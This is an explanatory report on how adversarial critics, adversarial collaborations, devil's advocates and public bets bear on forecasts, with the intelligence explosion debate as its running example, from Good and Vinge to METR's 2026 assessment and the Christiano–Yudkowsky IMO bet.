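# The role of adversarial critics in forecasting and in debates about an intelligence explosion

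## What an intelligence explosion is, and what critics of a forecast do

An intelligence explosion is a predicted runaway process in which artificial intelligence (AI) improves AI, each round faster than the one before, until it far exceeds human ability. The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked alongside Alan Turing, named the idea in the 1960s. For decades it interested mainly computer scientists and science fiction writers. By November 2026, almost every discussion of AI safety that the economist Noah Smith came across in San Francisco centred on it, according to his *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026).

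The prediction has had critics since it was first named. An adversarial critic sets out to find what is wrong with a forecast, either from conviction or because someone assigned them the job. Most critics of the intelligence explosion are sceptics, who doubt that it will happen or expect something much slower or weaker. Proponents think it is likely. We can answer how the sceptics' criticism affects the forecast, and the people who make or hear it, before we know whether the sceptics are right.

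### Good's argument and Vinge's

Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), began with a definition. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
2. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
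3. Its successors could do the same, so there would be an "intelligence explosion" and human intelligence would fall far behind.
4. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Much of this is true by definition, since a machine that beats everyone at every intellectual task also beats everyone at designing machines. But the definition does not guarantee that anyone can build the first such machine, or that improvements will keep coming at a growing pace. A designer better than any human might still find each improvement harder than the last, so that the gains shrink and the process eventually stops. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow but did not estimate how large the successive gains would be, and much of the later dispute is about their size.

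In reply to a critic, Good gave a reason to expect that human-level machines would quickly lead to ultraintelligent ones. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since the usual method of making human brains was easier. Good conceded that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical. But he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could get ultraintelligence for double the cost, though he did not say where the factor of two came from.

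He also put a date on the forecast: more probably than not, someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. That was wrong. His guesses about design have lasted better. He expected a very large artificial neural network that would learn partly through positive and negative reinforcement and would have great facility with language, which is a fair description of today's leading systems. (He also thought that tiny radio transmitters might connect the artificial neurons.)

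The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), extended Good's argument from a single machine to four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depend largely on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, so Vinge expected one of them to succeed within thirty years. Greater intelligence would then drive faster progress, including the creation of still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale. Vinge supported this mainly by analogy with evolution. People can try out changes in their heads thousands of times faster than natural selection can on living animals, and he expected machines that ran such simulations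 at much higher speeds to bring a change as great as the one from animals to humans. He called the event the Singularity, a point at which existing models of the world stop working.

Vinge was less hopeful than Good about control. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He was also more careful to say what would count against his forecast. If the Singularity was not coming, he wrote, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of design. This sign turned out to be ambiguous, because the speed of individual processors flattened in that decade while the total computing power available kept growing.

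*Recursive self-improvement*, another standard term, is the process by which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Some people use the term more strictly. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reserves it for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and adds "We are not there yet". In the looser sense the process has begun, since by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what "self" refers to, which is a reasonable question when people still choose the goals and judge the results.

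*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People call it fast or slow depending on how long it lasts. Vinge wondered what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first superhuman intelligence, which would be a very fast takeoff. One that took decades would be slow. A person can accept recursive self-improvement and still expect a slow takeoff, or none. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson consider what might hold back progress even after AI had taken over the research: experiments may need ever more computing power, and each new system takes time to train. Much also depends on the returns to research, meaning whether doubling research effort more than doubles software quality or less than doubles it.

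### Why the forecast is hard to test

A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days can check the forecasts by counting how many of those days were wet. Nobody can do this for an intelligence explosion, because there has never been one. Forecasters have to choose something to compare it with, and their forecasts depend heavily on that choice. Vinge chose the rise of humankind. The philosopher Dan Williams, in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), starts from the observation that extraordinary things rarely happen, so a claim about the largest and fastest transformation in history should begin with low odds. Williams is a sceptic but does not regard this as decisive, and nor should anyone else, because low starting odds only raise the amount of evidence a forecaster should require, and that evidence may still be found.

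The argument also has several steps, and small disagreements about each of them multiply. Suppose an explosion requires four things to happen. Someone who gives each an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets 41% overall, while someone who gives each 60% gets 13%. Neither is unreasonable at any single step, yet the first thinks an explosion about three times as likely as the second does. Adding routes to a list like Vinge's raises the overall probability, because only one of them has to work. Four independent routes with a 20% chance each give a 59% chance that at least one succeeds. People therefore tend to get a lower number when they lay the argument out as a chain of requirements than when they lay it out as a set of alternatives.

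For the same reason, good evidence about one step may be weak evidence about the next. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and sceptic, argues that delegating tasks to AI is not the same as automating them, which is not the same as automating a whole process, and so on through faster progress and recursive self-improvement to an intelligence explosion. The most direct measurement so far concerns the middle of that sequence. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for around 80% of the acceleration.

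That strongly supports the claim that AI speeds up AI research. What it implies about an explosion depends on whether the speed-up leads to further speed-ups. Cotra calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the size of the speed-up is uncertain. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR's figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Using public data, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures. Two straight lines fit those three best, one for models that reason at length before answering and a flatter one for those that do not, but several accelerating curves fit almost as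 well. The early stages of a runaway acceleration can therefore be hard to distinguish from a single shift to a faster but steady trend.

Outsiders also cannot easily settle the matter by examining the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR said that even the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

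Feedback also comes late. Good's forecast took more than thirty years to fail, and its failure discredited his date but not his mechanism. Vinge's window does not close until 2030. Proponents now give nearer dates. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in May 2026 that some AI model would handle the whole training of the next one before 2029, and put the odds at 60% or more. That prediction can be checked soon, but one outcome cannot show whether 60% was the right number, and a model could train its successor without setting off an explosion. Narayanan adds that people notice at once when they are getting more done but can recognise real scientific progress only in retrospect. If takeoff is fast, the decisive evidence might come too late for anyone to act on it.

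### Kinds of critic

When events take this long to show whether a forecast was right, other people do most of the correcting. A critic who believes an objection may press it differently from one who has only agreed to raise it.

An *authentic dissenter* holds the opposing view, as the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam does. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argues against an imminent explosion. Noah Smith persuaded him to publish the case after a long private debate between them. A *devil's advocate* is assigned to argue against a view, whether or not they reject it. Pure cases are rare in this dispute. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, came close to arranging one in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), where his colleague Max Farrens read out objections from the audience for him to answer. Farrens had also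 worked with Patel on much of the writing, so the opposition was mild.

An *outside reviewer* checks someone else's work, usually with access that the public lacks. METR has twice reviewed Anthropic's published assessments of the risks from automated research. METR (2026) judged in May that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey of staff's use of the models was too small and too coarse to reveal much about risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published that November, was milder. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

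A *debate opponent* answers a particular person in front of an audience. The economist Robin Hanson did this in 2008, when he exchanged blog posts with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading proponent of a fast takeoff. An *adversarial collaborator* conducts a study with an opponent after they agree what evidence would count for each side. The Forecasting Research Institute organised a project of roughly this kind between people who were worried about AI catastrophe and people who were not. It had them search for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's view on the larger dispute.

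One person can fill several of these roles. Hanson was a debate opponent in 2008 and also an authentic dissenter, because he actually rejected the idea of a fast takeoff.

### Four things a critic might achieve

Critics can clarify a concept, for example by getting people to stop using a word in two senses or to put a date on a vague prediction. They can correct a model by finding an error in its equations, data or assumptions that its makers then fix. They can change the minds of the proponents or the audience. They can also make forecasts more accurate, though this can only be confirmed once the outcome is known. The rest of this report judges critics by these four tests, and a critic can pass one and fail another.

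Vinge's essay, for example, responds to the writer Charles Platt, who had complained that AI enthusiasts had been promising the same thing "for the last thirty years", always for a comfortably distant date. Vinge accepted the point and replaced his own "next thirty years" with a definite range, saying that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Platt's complaint made the claim clearer and gave later readers something to check, but it did not change Vinge's mind or make the forecast more likely to be right. Bowden's remark similarly provoked Good into stating an assumption about costs, but did not otherwise change his view.

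Correcting a model need not improve its forecast either. A model might put the speed-up from AI at twice its true value and the growth of computing power at half its true value. If the forecast depends on the product of the two, the errors cancel, and a critic who corrects only the speed-up makes the forecast worse even though the model has improved. A debate can also make a bystander's forecast more accurate when neither side changes its view. If a proponent says 2028, a sceptic says 2050 and the event comes in 2037, a bystander who split the difference and predicted 2039 would be only two years out.

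A critic may also change how much weight investors, officials and the public give to the idea of an intelligence explosion, an effect that none of the four tests covers. Salvaggio, for instance, presents the explosion as one of the promises of the AI boom, and sets METR's findings beside Anthropic's plan to sell shares that same month at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. A reader might then trust the forecast less without having learned of any particular error in it.

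There are three main views of what critics contribute. The first is that they improve forecasts, because people who have to answer a determined opponent find mistakes they would otherwise miss. The second is that argument settles little, and that these disputes progress when the parties make bets with set dates or measure what they disagree about. The third is that critics mainly affect how seriously other people take a forecast, and have much less effect on its content or accuracy.

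## The case that critics improve forecasts

The belief that critics improve forecasts applies a much older argument about opinions in general, which the philosopher John Stuart Mill made in *On Liberty* in 1859. Mill wrote that people are often wrong but can correct their mistakes "by discussion and experience". Experience alone is not enough, because the meaning of facts is rarely clear until people argue about it. Mill therefore thought that people deserve confidence in their own judgement only if they have listened to everything that others could say against it.

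John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that opponents are useful whether or not they are right. If an accepted opinion is false, they may replace it with a true one, and if it is partly true, they may supply the missing part. Even when it is wholly true, having to defend it keeps its holders aware of the reasons for it. "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that," he wrote in the chapter "Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion". He reckoned that on complicated subjects, three-quarters of the argument for a disputed opinion consists of explaining away whatever seems to favour a different one. In the debate about an intelligence explosion, proponents have to explain why earlier technologies took decades to transform the economy, and sceptics why METR found Anthropic's models improving at about twice their earlier rate.

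Mill argued that students will not feel the force of an opposing case if they hear it only from their own teachers, with refutations attached. He thought they must hear it from "persons who actually believe" it and who do their utmost to defend it. He recommended a devil's advocate only where no such opponents exist. The term originally referred to the official who argued against candidates for sainthood in the Catholic Church.

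The philosopher of science Karl Popper put criticism at the centre of knowledge because no number of successes can prove a general theory, but a genuine failure can refute it. Scientists therefore learn most from attempts to show that a theory is false. They are often too attached to their own theories to try very hard, and Popper did not expect them to overcome this individually. He attributed scientific objectivity to "the friendly-hostile co-operation of many scientists", in a passage that *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) uses as its epigraph. On this account, a proponent of an intelligence explosion may be thoroughly biased without much harm, provided that equally determined people are trying to refute the forecast and the proponent has to answer them.

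In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued that reasoning evolved mainly for persuading other people and judging their attempts at persuasion, which might explain why critics help. On their account, people producing arguments look for support and settle for weak reasons, but they judge other people's arguments more strictly. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Trouche and colleagues tested this by having people solve reasoning problems and justify their answers, then presenting some of those justifications as another participant's. More than half of the people who did not notice rejected their own arguments, and they did so more often when their answer was wrong. If Mercier and Sperber are right, a forecaster cannot get the benefit of a critic just by trying harder to be self-critical.

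### Adversarial collaboration

Academic controversy supplies plenty of opponents, but the psychologist Daniel Kahneman considered it a terrible way to advance science. Critics, complained Kahneman, in *Adversarial Collaboration*, usually caricature a position, refute the weakest argument in the caricature and declare the whole position destroyed. He proposed that opponents carry out a study together instead. As he and others developed it, the procedure runs roughly as follows:

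1. The opponents write down where they disagree and what each of them expects the study to find.
2. They choose an arbiter whom both sides trust. The arbiter keeps the records and helps to settle disputes.
3. They design the study together, so that neither side can choose a method that favours its own theory.
4. They accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may propose another experiment after seeing the results.
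5. They publish the results jointly, whichever side these favour.

The fourth step reflects Kahneman's experience with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. They disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect, so he designed experiments, and she agreed that the results he expected would contradict her theory. He got those results, but within minutes she found a plausible way to reconcile them with her theory. When she later designed a test of his view, he did the same. Kahneman called this the "15 IQ point benefit". Before a result is known, people reason forward from their theory and cannot easily see how they would accommodate a surprise. Afterwards they can work backward from the result to a slightly amended theory, which is much easier, and they do it in good faith.

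He took part in three joint experimental projects, all of which produced messy results that neither side had predicted correctly. He came to think this was a good sign, because theorists tend to choose experiments they intuitively expect to come out well, while an opponent pushes for ones that might embarrass them.

The psychologists Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock have campaigned for wider use of the method. They complained in *Keep your enemies close* (2022), written with two colleagues, that scholars too often conduct "performative research to score points" and leave contradictory claims unresolved for decades. Publishing plans and data in advance makes cheating harder, but researchers can still define their terms to protect their theory. An opponent who helps design the study can object to such definitions. Error Statistics' *Severity and Adversarial Collaborations (i)* (2025) quotes Ceci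 and colleagues, who argue that readers should have more confidence in the conclusion because each side has a strong motive to test the other's predictions severely.

*An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) is a good example of the argument over definitions. It tested whether conservatives, or extremists of either side, hold their beliefs more rigidly than other people. The opponents listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity and discarded any that one of them thought flawed. The only one left was how far people revise a political belief when they see evidence. A neutral moderator then analysed two studies with 6,181 participants. Conservatives were more rigid than liberals by about a twentieth of a standard deviation, and the effects of extremism were also very small. People who argue about the acceleration of AI research could use a similar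 exercise, since METR's estimate depends heavily on how it analyses the benchmarks.

Isch and colleagues questioned 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. One said of people's minds, "They just open them a little wider." None of the 29 thought the results favoured the opponent's view over their own, and five complained that the opponent had not moved far enough. Yet most considered the work better than their other research, and 27 would do it again. They were probably more enthusiastic than average, since all had finished or nearly finished a project, and 58 of the 87 people approached did not take part.

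### A test of two theories of consciousness

In one of the most ambitious completed projects, supporters of two theories of consciousness worked with neutral researchers for seven years. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025, *Nature*) reports the results. Proponents of integrated information theory (IIT) hold that consciousness is a network's intrinsic ability to influence itself, and locate it mainly towards the back of the cortex. Proponents of global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) hold that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and give a central role to the prefrontal cortex, at the front.

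The two sides agreed on what each side predicted, and on what would count as failure, before anyone collected data. Neutral teams then recorded the brain activity of 256 people who looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The teams used three recording methods, including electrodes inside the skulls of 34 epilepsy patients.

| Question | IIT's proponents predicted | GNWT's proponents predicted | Result |
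|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold information about what a person sees? | Mostly at the back, with nothing added by the front | The prefrontal cortex is necessary | Signals from either region distinguished faces from objects. Only signals from the back reliably showed which way a face was turned. |
| What happens while an image stays in view? | Sustained activity at the back | A burst at the front when the image appears and another when it disappears | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back recorded sustained activity. At the front many recorded the first burst, but none of 655 showed the predicted pair. |
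| Which regions synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts | The front and the areas that recognise categories, briefly | The measure chosen in advance supported neither side. A second, exploratory measure found the brief link to the front. |

Each theory therefore failed an important test. GNWT's proponents could not easily blame the equipment for the missing second burst, because electrodes elsewhere had detected the image's disappearance and the front of the brain had responded strongly to its appearance. IIT's proponents had a better excuse for the missing synchrony, since only 12 electrodes lay in the relevant early visual areas. The predictions were about where and when each theory's process occurs in the brain, so proponents of either theory could also give them up and keep its mathematical core, much as later proponents of an intelligence explosion gave up Good's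 date and kept his mechanism.

Neither side conceded, and the neutral researchers declined to name a winner, publishing each side's interpretation alongside their own. IIT's proponents considered their overall claim about the back of the cortex corroborated, though they accepted that the prediction about synchrony had failed. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) notes that GNWT's proponents published their own reading of the data. The New York Times (2025) reported that the organisers ran into the kind of conflict they had hoped to avoid. After they announced the first results in 2023, a public row broke out over whether IIT was a scientific theory at all.

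The one concession was on a separate question. In 1998 Christof Koch, a proponent of IIT, bet the philosopher David Chalmers that scientists would locate consciousness in the brain within 25 years. They did not, and Koch gave Chalmers a bottle of Madeira. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025) tells that story and repeats Kahneman's argument that a collaboration might change other people's minds even if the opponents do not budge. That is plausible, but the project did not measure other people's opinions. Its clearest achievement was to get each side to commit to predictions specific enough to be proved wrong.

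Researchers have begun to use AI to make adversarial collaborations easier. People tend to overestimate the share of minority faces in a display, and two camps disagreed about whether they overestimate even more when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority in their own community. Barbara Mellers, who had been the arbiter in one of Kahneman's early collaborations, took up the dispute with Yuan and other colleagues in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026). They used large language models to extract and organise the competing claims and to draft possible experiments. The researchers then refined the drafts into two experiments and found that people did overestimate more when the group was also a minority in their community. Afterwards, the two camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged.

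This collaboration ended better than the consciousness project, though it addressed a much narrower question. Mellers and colleagues did not run a comparable collaboration without AI, so it is unclear how much the models helped. The researchers suggest that an AI can also act as an impartial observer and make the process seem fairer. That would be harder in a dispute about the future of AI, where one side may distrust a model built by a company with a stake in the answer.

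### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

Adversarial collaborations take years and require a willing opponent. Appointing a devil's advocate is much easier, and there is some evidence that it works. In a 1990 meta-analysis, the management researcher Charles Schwenk found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003). Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, likewise wrote that past research had found groups doing better with a devil's advocate than with unchallenged expert advice. They reported the same advantage for dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also presents an alternative plan.

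The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth asked whether an assigned critic is as good as a sincere one. She describes two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, people sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation to award in a personal injury case. They could choose among eight amounts, from under $75,000 to over $525,000, and every participant initially favoured less than $150,000. The messages that appeared to come from the rest of the group were scripted. In some groups everyone seemed to agree. In others one person argued for a high award, using the same arguments whether the position was presented as a sincere opinion or as a devil's advocate role assigned by the experimenter.

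Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts supporting the position they already held, which is roughly the opposite of what the exercise was meant to achieve.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether a more convincing devil's advocate would do better. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds with an accomplice of the experimenters, who always typed the same dissenting script. In one version the accomplice was simply a dissenter. In the other three the experimenter asked the accomplice to play devil's advocate, and the group either did not know the accomplice's real opinion, knew that it was the opposite of the script, or knew that it matched. Participants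 then proposed as many solutions as they could. Only those who had faced the plain dissenter came up with more solutions, and more creative ones. The devil's advocate had no significant effect, even when the group knew that the accomplice agreed with the script.

Nemeth's explanation is that people can't persuade someone who is playing a part, so they treat the exchange differently. In an interview with Behavioral Scientist, *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she adds that a challenge can free people from the majority's influence even when the challenger is wrong. By this reasoning, a convinced sceptic such as Naam should help AI forecasters more than a friendly colleague who reads out objections.

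Nemeth's experiments do not contradict Schwenk's result. He compared having a devil's advocate with having none, and a poor substitute for a dissenter might still be better than no criticism. A more serious problem is that Nemeth counted thoughts and solutions, which does not show whether people's judgments were accurate. The injury case had no correct award. A person who considers more possibilities may also give too much weight to a bad one.

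Arguing also seems to hurt real teams. De Dreu and Weingart combined workplace and laboratory studies and found that teams that disagreed more about the task itself performed worse on average. The researchers had expected such disagreement to help. The finding is a correlation, and teams that are already doing badly may have more to argue about, but it still counts against any simple rule that more dissent is better.

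### Forecasters in teams

In the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock, Mellers and their colleagues recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. They randomly assigned some to work alone and others to work in online teams, and advised team members on how to question each other's reasoning without being too polite or too hostile. Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that in the first year the teams were on average 23% more accurate than the individuals.

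The project then grouped its best performers into their own teams. These were the first superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly of near-term world events. They became about 50% more accurate than the year before. Luckbox, a trade magazine, notes that the project's forecasters outperformed intelligence analysts who had access to classified data.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to criticism, because the experiment compared teams with individuals, not argumentative teams with agreeable ones. Team members also shared news and encouraged each other to update their forecasts, and the new superforecasters had a reputation to live up to. The members all wanted a good score, whereas proponents and sceptics of an intelligence explosion often have reputations, and sometimes money, tied to opposite answers.

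### Whether the results carry over to long-range forecasts

The main objection to applying this research to an intelligence explosion is that nobody can look up the answer. Some of the largest benefits of discussion appear in logic puzzles, where a group member who sees the answer can demonstrate it to the others. In *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998), Moshman and Geil asked students which of four cards they should turn over to test a rule. Only 9% of those who worked alone got it right, compared with 75% of the groups. Nobody can demonstrate what AI will be able to do in 2040, so a group that argues about it may just follow its most persuasive member.

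Most of the tournament questions had known answers within months, so forecasters could learn whose objections were worth listening to. Tetlock and Gardner saw no evidence that anyone can forecast geopolitics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious. Popper was more pessimistic, arguing in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can scientifically predict the future growth of knowledge, because we cannot know today what we shall only discover tomorrow. His argument applies to forecasts of an intelligence explosion, which are predictions about the growth of knowledge.

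Defenders of criticism can reply that opponents matter most where proof is impossible. Mill thought that students could learn geometry without hearing opponents, since all the argument is on one side, but that they could not learn politics or morals that way. A critic can also find faults in a forecast before the outcome is known. Without waiting to learn whether a catastrophe would happen, METR saw that Anthropic's survey of its staff was too small to support the company's conclusion. Opponents can also look for disagreements about the near future, as the Forecasting Research Institute had them do in its project on AI risk, so that they get some feedback within a few years.

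This reply is good on clearer concepts and sounder models but weaker on accuracy. If a critic corrects an estimate of how much AI will speed up research next year, that forecast improves. How much the correction helps with a forecast of an intelligence explosion depends on how closely the two are connected, which proponents and sceptics also disagree about.

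## The case that bets and measurements settle more than argument

Proponents and sceptics of an intelligence explosion have argued for decades, and some observers doubt that more argument will help. They would rather each side make a prediction with a deadline and bet money on it.

Kahneman wanted joint experiments to replace academic controversy. He said that people usually conduct controversy as a contest to embarrass each other, and that it can go on indefinitely. Gerd Gigerenzer, he said, had published a first critique of his work thirty-seven years earlier and was "still not done with me". Kahneman stopped replying to hostile papers. The psychology blog post *Adversarial Collaborations* quotes and rejects his remark that controversy is "a waste of effort".

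Kahneman blamed this only partly on bad manners. He thought people believe their reasons because they already believe the conclusion, so refuting the reasons does not change their minds. In experiments by the psychologist Lee Ross, people tried to pick out genuine suicide notes and then heard how well they had done. Those told they had done well rated themselves as more empathetic, and still did after the experimenters said the scores had been a mix-up. Someone who has defended a forecast in public for years also has a reputation at stake.

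An audience may not help settle a debate, because it tends to reward eloquence. Hanson (1990) complained in *Could Gambling Save Science* that academic success depends more on "telling a good story" than on being right. Where experiments give quick, direct feedback, a disliked researcher who keeps being right can still earn a reputation. Nobody gets such feedback on an unprecedented event, and people who argue about one often just trade analogies. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post, calls this "reference class tennis". Yudkowsky compares advanced AI to nuclear weapons and the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which either worked or did not. His opponent Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, compares it to chess programs and ships, which improved gradually. Both sets of examples are accurate, so adding more examples will not settle the disagreement.

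### How a bet makes a claim precise

Hanson proposed betting markets on scientific questions. A bank sells a pair of coupons for $10. One pays $10 if a claim turns out to be true and the other pays $10 if it turns out to be false, so the bank takes no risk. People then trade the coupons, and if the "true" coupon sells for $3.20, the price implies a 32% chance that the claim is true. Hanson imagined how this might have helped Alfred Wegener, whose theory of continental drift most geologists dismissed as impossible. Wegener could have offered a small bet at odds that implied a 20% chance that he would be proved right. His opponents would have had to risk money against him to lower that figure, because ridicule alone would not have changed it.

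A bet also needs terms that a stranger could apply. In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll proposed a wager on "explosive" growth driven by AI, and within two days he and the philosopher William MacAskill had agreed on a definition. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, American output per person, adjusted for inflation, rises by at least 15% within a year. Moll and MacAskill compare each quarter with the highest level reached at least a year before, so that recovery from a recession does not count. Without that clause, an economy that lost 15% of its output and regained it within a year would qualify, since a rise from 85 to 100 is almost 18%. They also agreed to count only humans in the population, in case official statisticians ever include AI systems.

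Two people joined MacAskill and one joined Moll, bringing the stakes to $60,000 against $240,000. At those odds, a bettor expects to gain by backing fast growth if they think its probability is above 20%. The bet therefore shows whether each person's estimate is above or below 20%, but someone who believed 25% and someone who believed 90% could both have taken MacAskill's side. It also tests a consequence of an intelligence explosion, not the explosion itself. MacAskill might lose even if one happened, because AI could improve enormously before factories, regulators and customers were able to make much use of it.

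Hanson anticipated several difficulties of this kind. He suggested that judges could declare a claim too vague to decide, and that most people would bet on condition that the judges did not do so. If a bet would take a long time to settle, he pointed out, people could sell it early, just as fifty-year-olds can buy forty-year bonds and sell them before they mature. But he admitted that waiting decades for other investors to recognise their mistake might bring poor returns. He also thought that few people would bet on a nuclear war destroying civilisation, or on technology soon making everyone too rich to care about money, even if they expected it to happen. This is a serious problem for bets on an intelligence explosion, because many proponents expect either great wealth or catastrophe, and the winnings would be worth little in both cases.

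### Kurzweil against Kapor

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. It was the first bet on Long Bets, which Wired described as a way for any sceptic to challenge a grandiose prediction. The organisers keep the terms public until the bet is settled, and the stakes go to charity.

Alan Turing had proposed in 1950 that a judge chat by text with people and a machine and try to tell them apart. He did not specify how long the conversations should last or how expert the judge should be. Kurzweil and Kapor filled these gaps in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002):

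1. Three judges each spend two hours chatting by text with each of four candidates, who are one computer and three people the judges do not know.
2. Each judge says which candidates are human. The computer has to fool at least two of the three judges.
3. Each judge also ranks the candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

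They even defined a human, as a biological person without machine or genetic enhancement beyond what was normal in 2001. But they called for at least three such trials in each session without specifying how many the computer has to pass. A committee with one member from each side and a neutral third will have to settle points like this.

Kurzweil is the favourite to win. In October 2025 forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a pass in time at 85%, on a question written by Barnett (2020). But an anonymous commenter on *AGI When?*, a prediction market, argued that he could still lose on a technicality because nobody will train an AI to lie as thoroughly as the test requires. A machine would have to invent a human life story and hide whatever it does better than people. In 2002 it was natural to assume that a computer able to pass for human would be roughly as intelligent as one. Companies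 have since built AI systems that outperform most people at difficult work without trying to pass for human, so by 2029 the bet may mainly show whether anyone wanted to build an AI that could.

### Christiano against Yudkowsky

Christiano and Yudkowsky both took the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously but disagreed about what would come before it. Christiano expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it ever doubled in a single year, which would give people ample warning. Yudkowsky thought a sudden leap might come with little warning. In late 2021 they spent hours in an online chat struggling to find a prediction on which they differed. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says "these worlds look the same until you are dead", because both men expected steady progress for some time.

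Yudkowsky named some events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as a four-year doubling of the economy before the end of the world. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet until the end was near. Christiano therefore suggested conceding if, for example, growth jumped from under 10% one year to 50% the next, though he called this "kind of unsatisfying".

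Christiano and Yudkowsky settled for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students with six very hard problems, at which about 8% of contestants win gold. Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold under its time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025, and 4% that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put gold at 16% or more, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano had originally said less than 4% and raised his figure after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. Yudkowsky had at one point said the ability would exist by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant before that summer's contest. Christiano tried to clear up the confusion in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*.

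In July 2025 an AI won gold by either definition. Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google DeepMind's system had solved five of the six problems within the time limit, and that the Olympiad's coordinators had given it 35 points out of 42. OpenAI had announced a gold-level result two days earlier. In a blog post with the same title as Luong and Lockhart's, Willison noted that both systems had the same score and had failed only on the sixth problem, normally the hardest. Christiano confirmed that he had lost on gold, though his more confident forecast about the hardest problem held up that year. A year later, a model from the Chinese company RedNote solved all six problems, as Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*.

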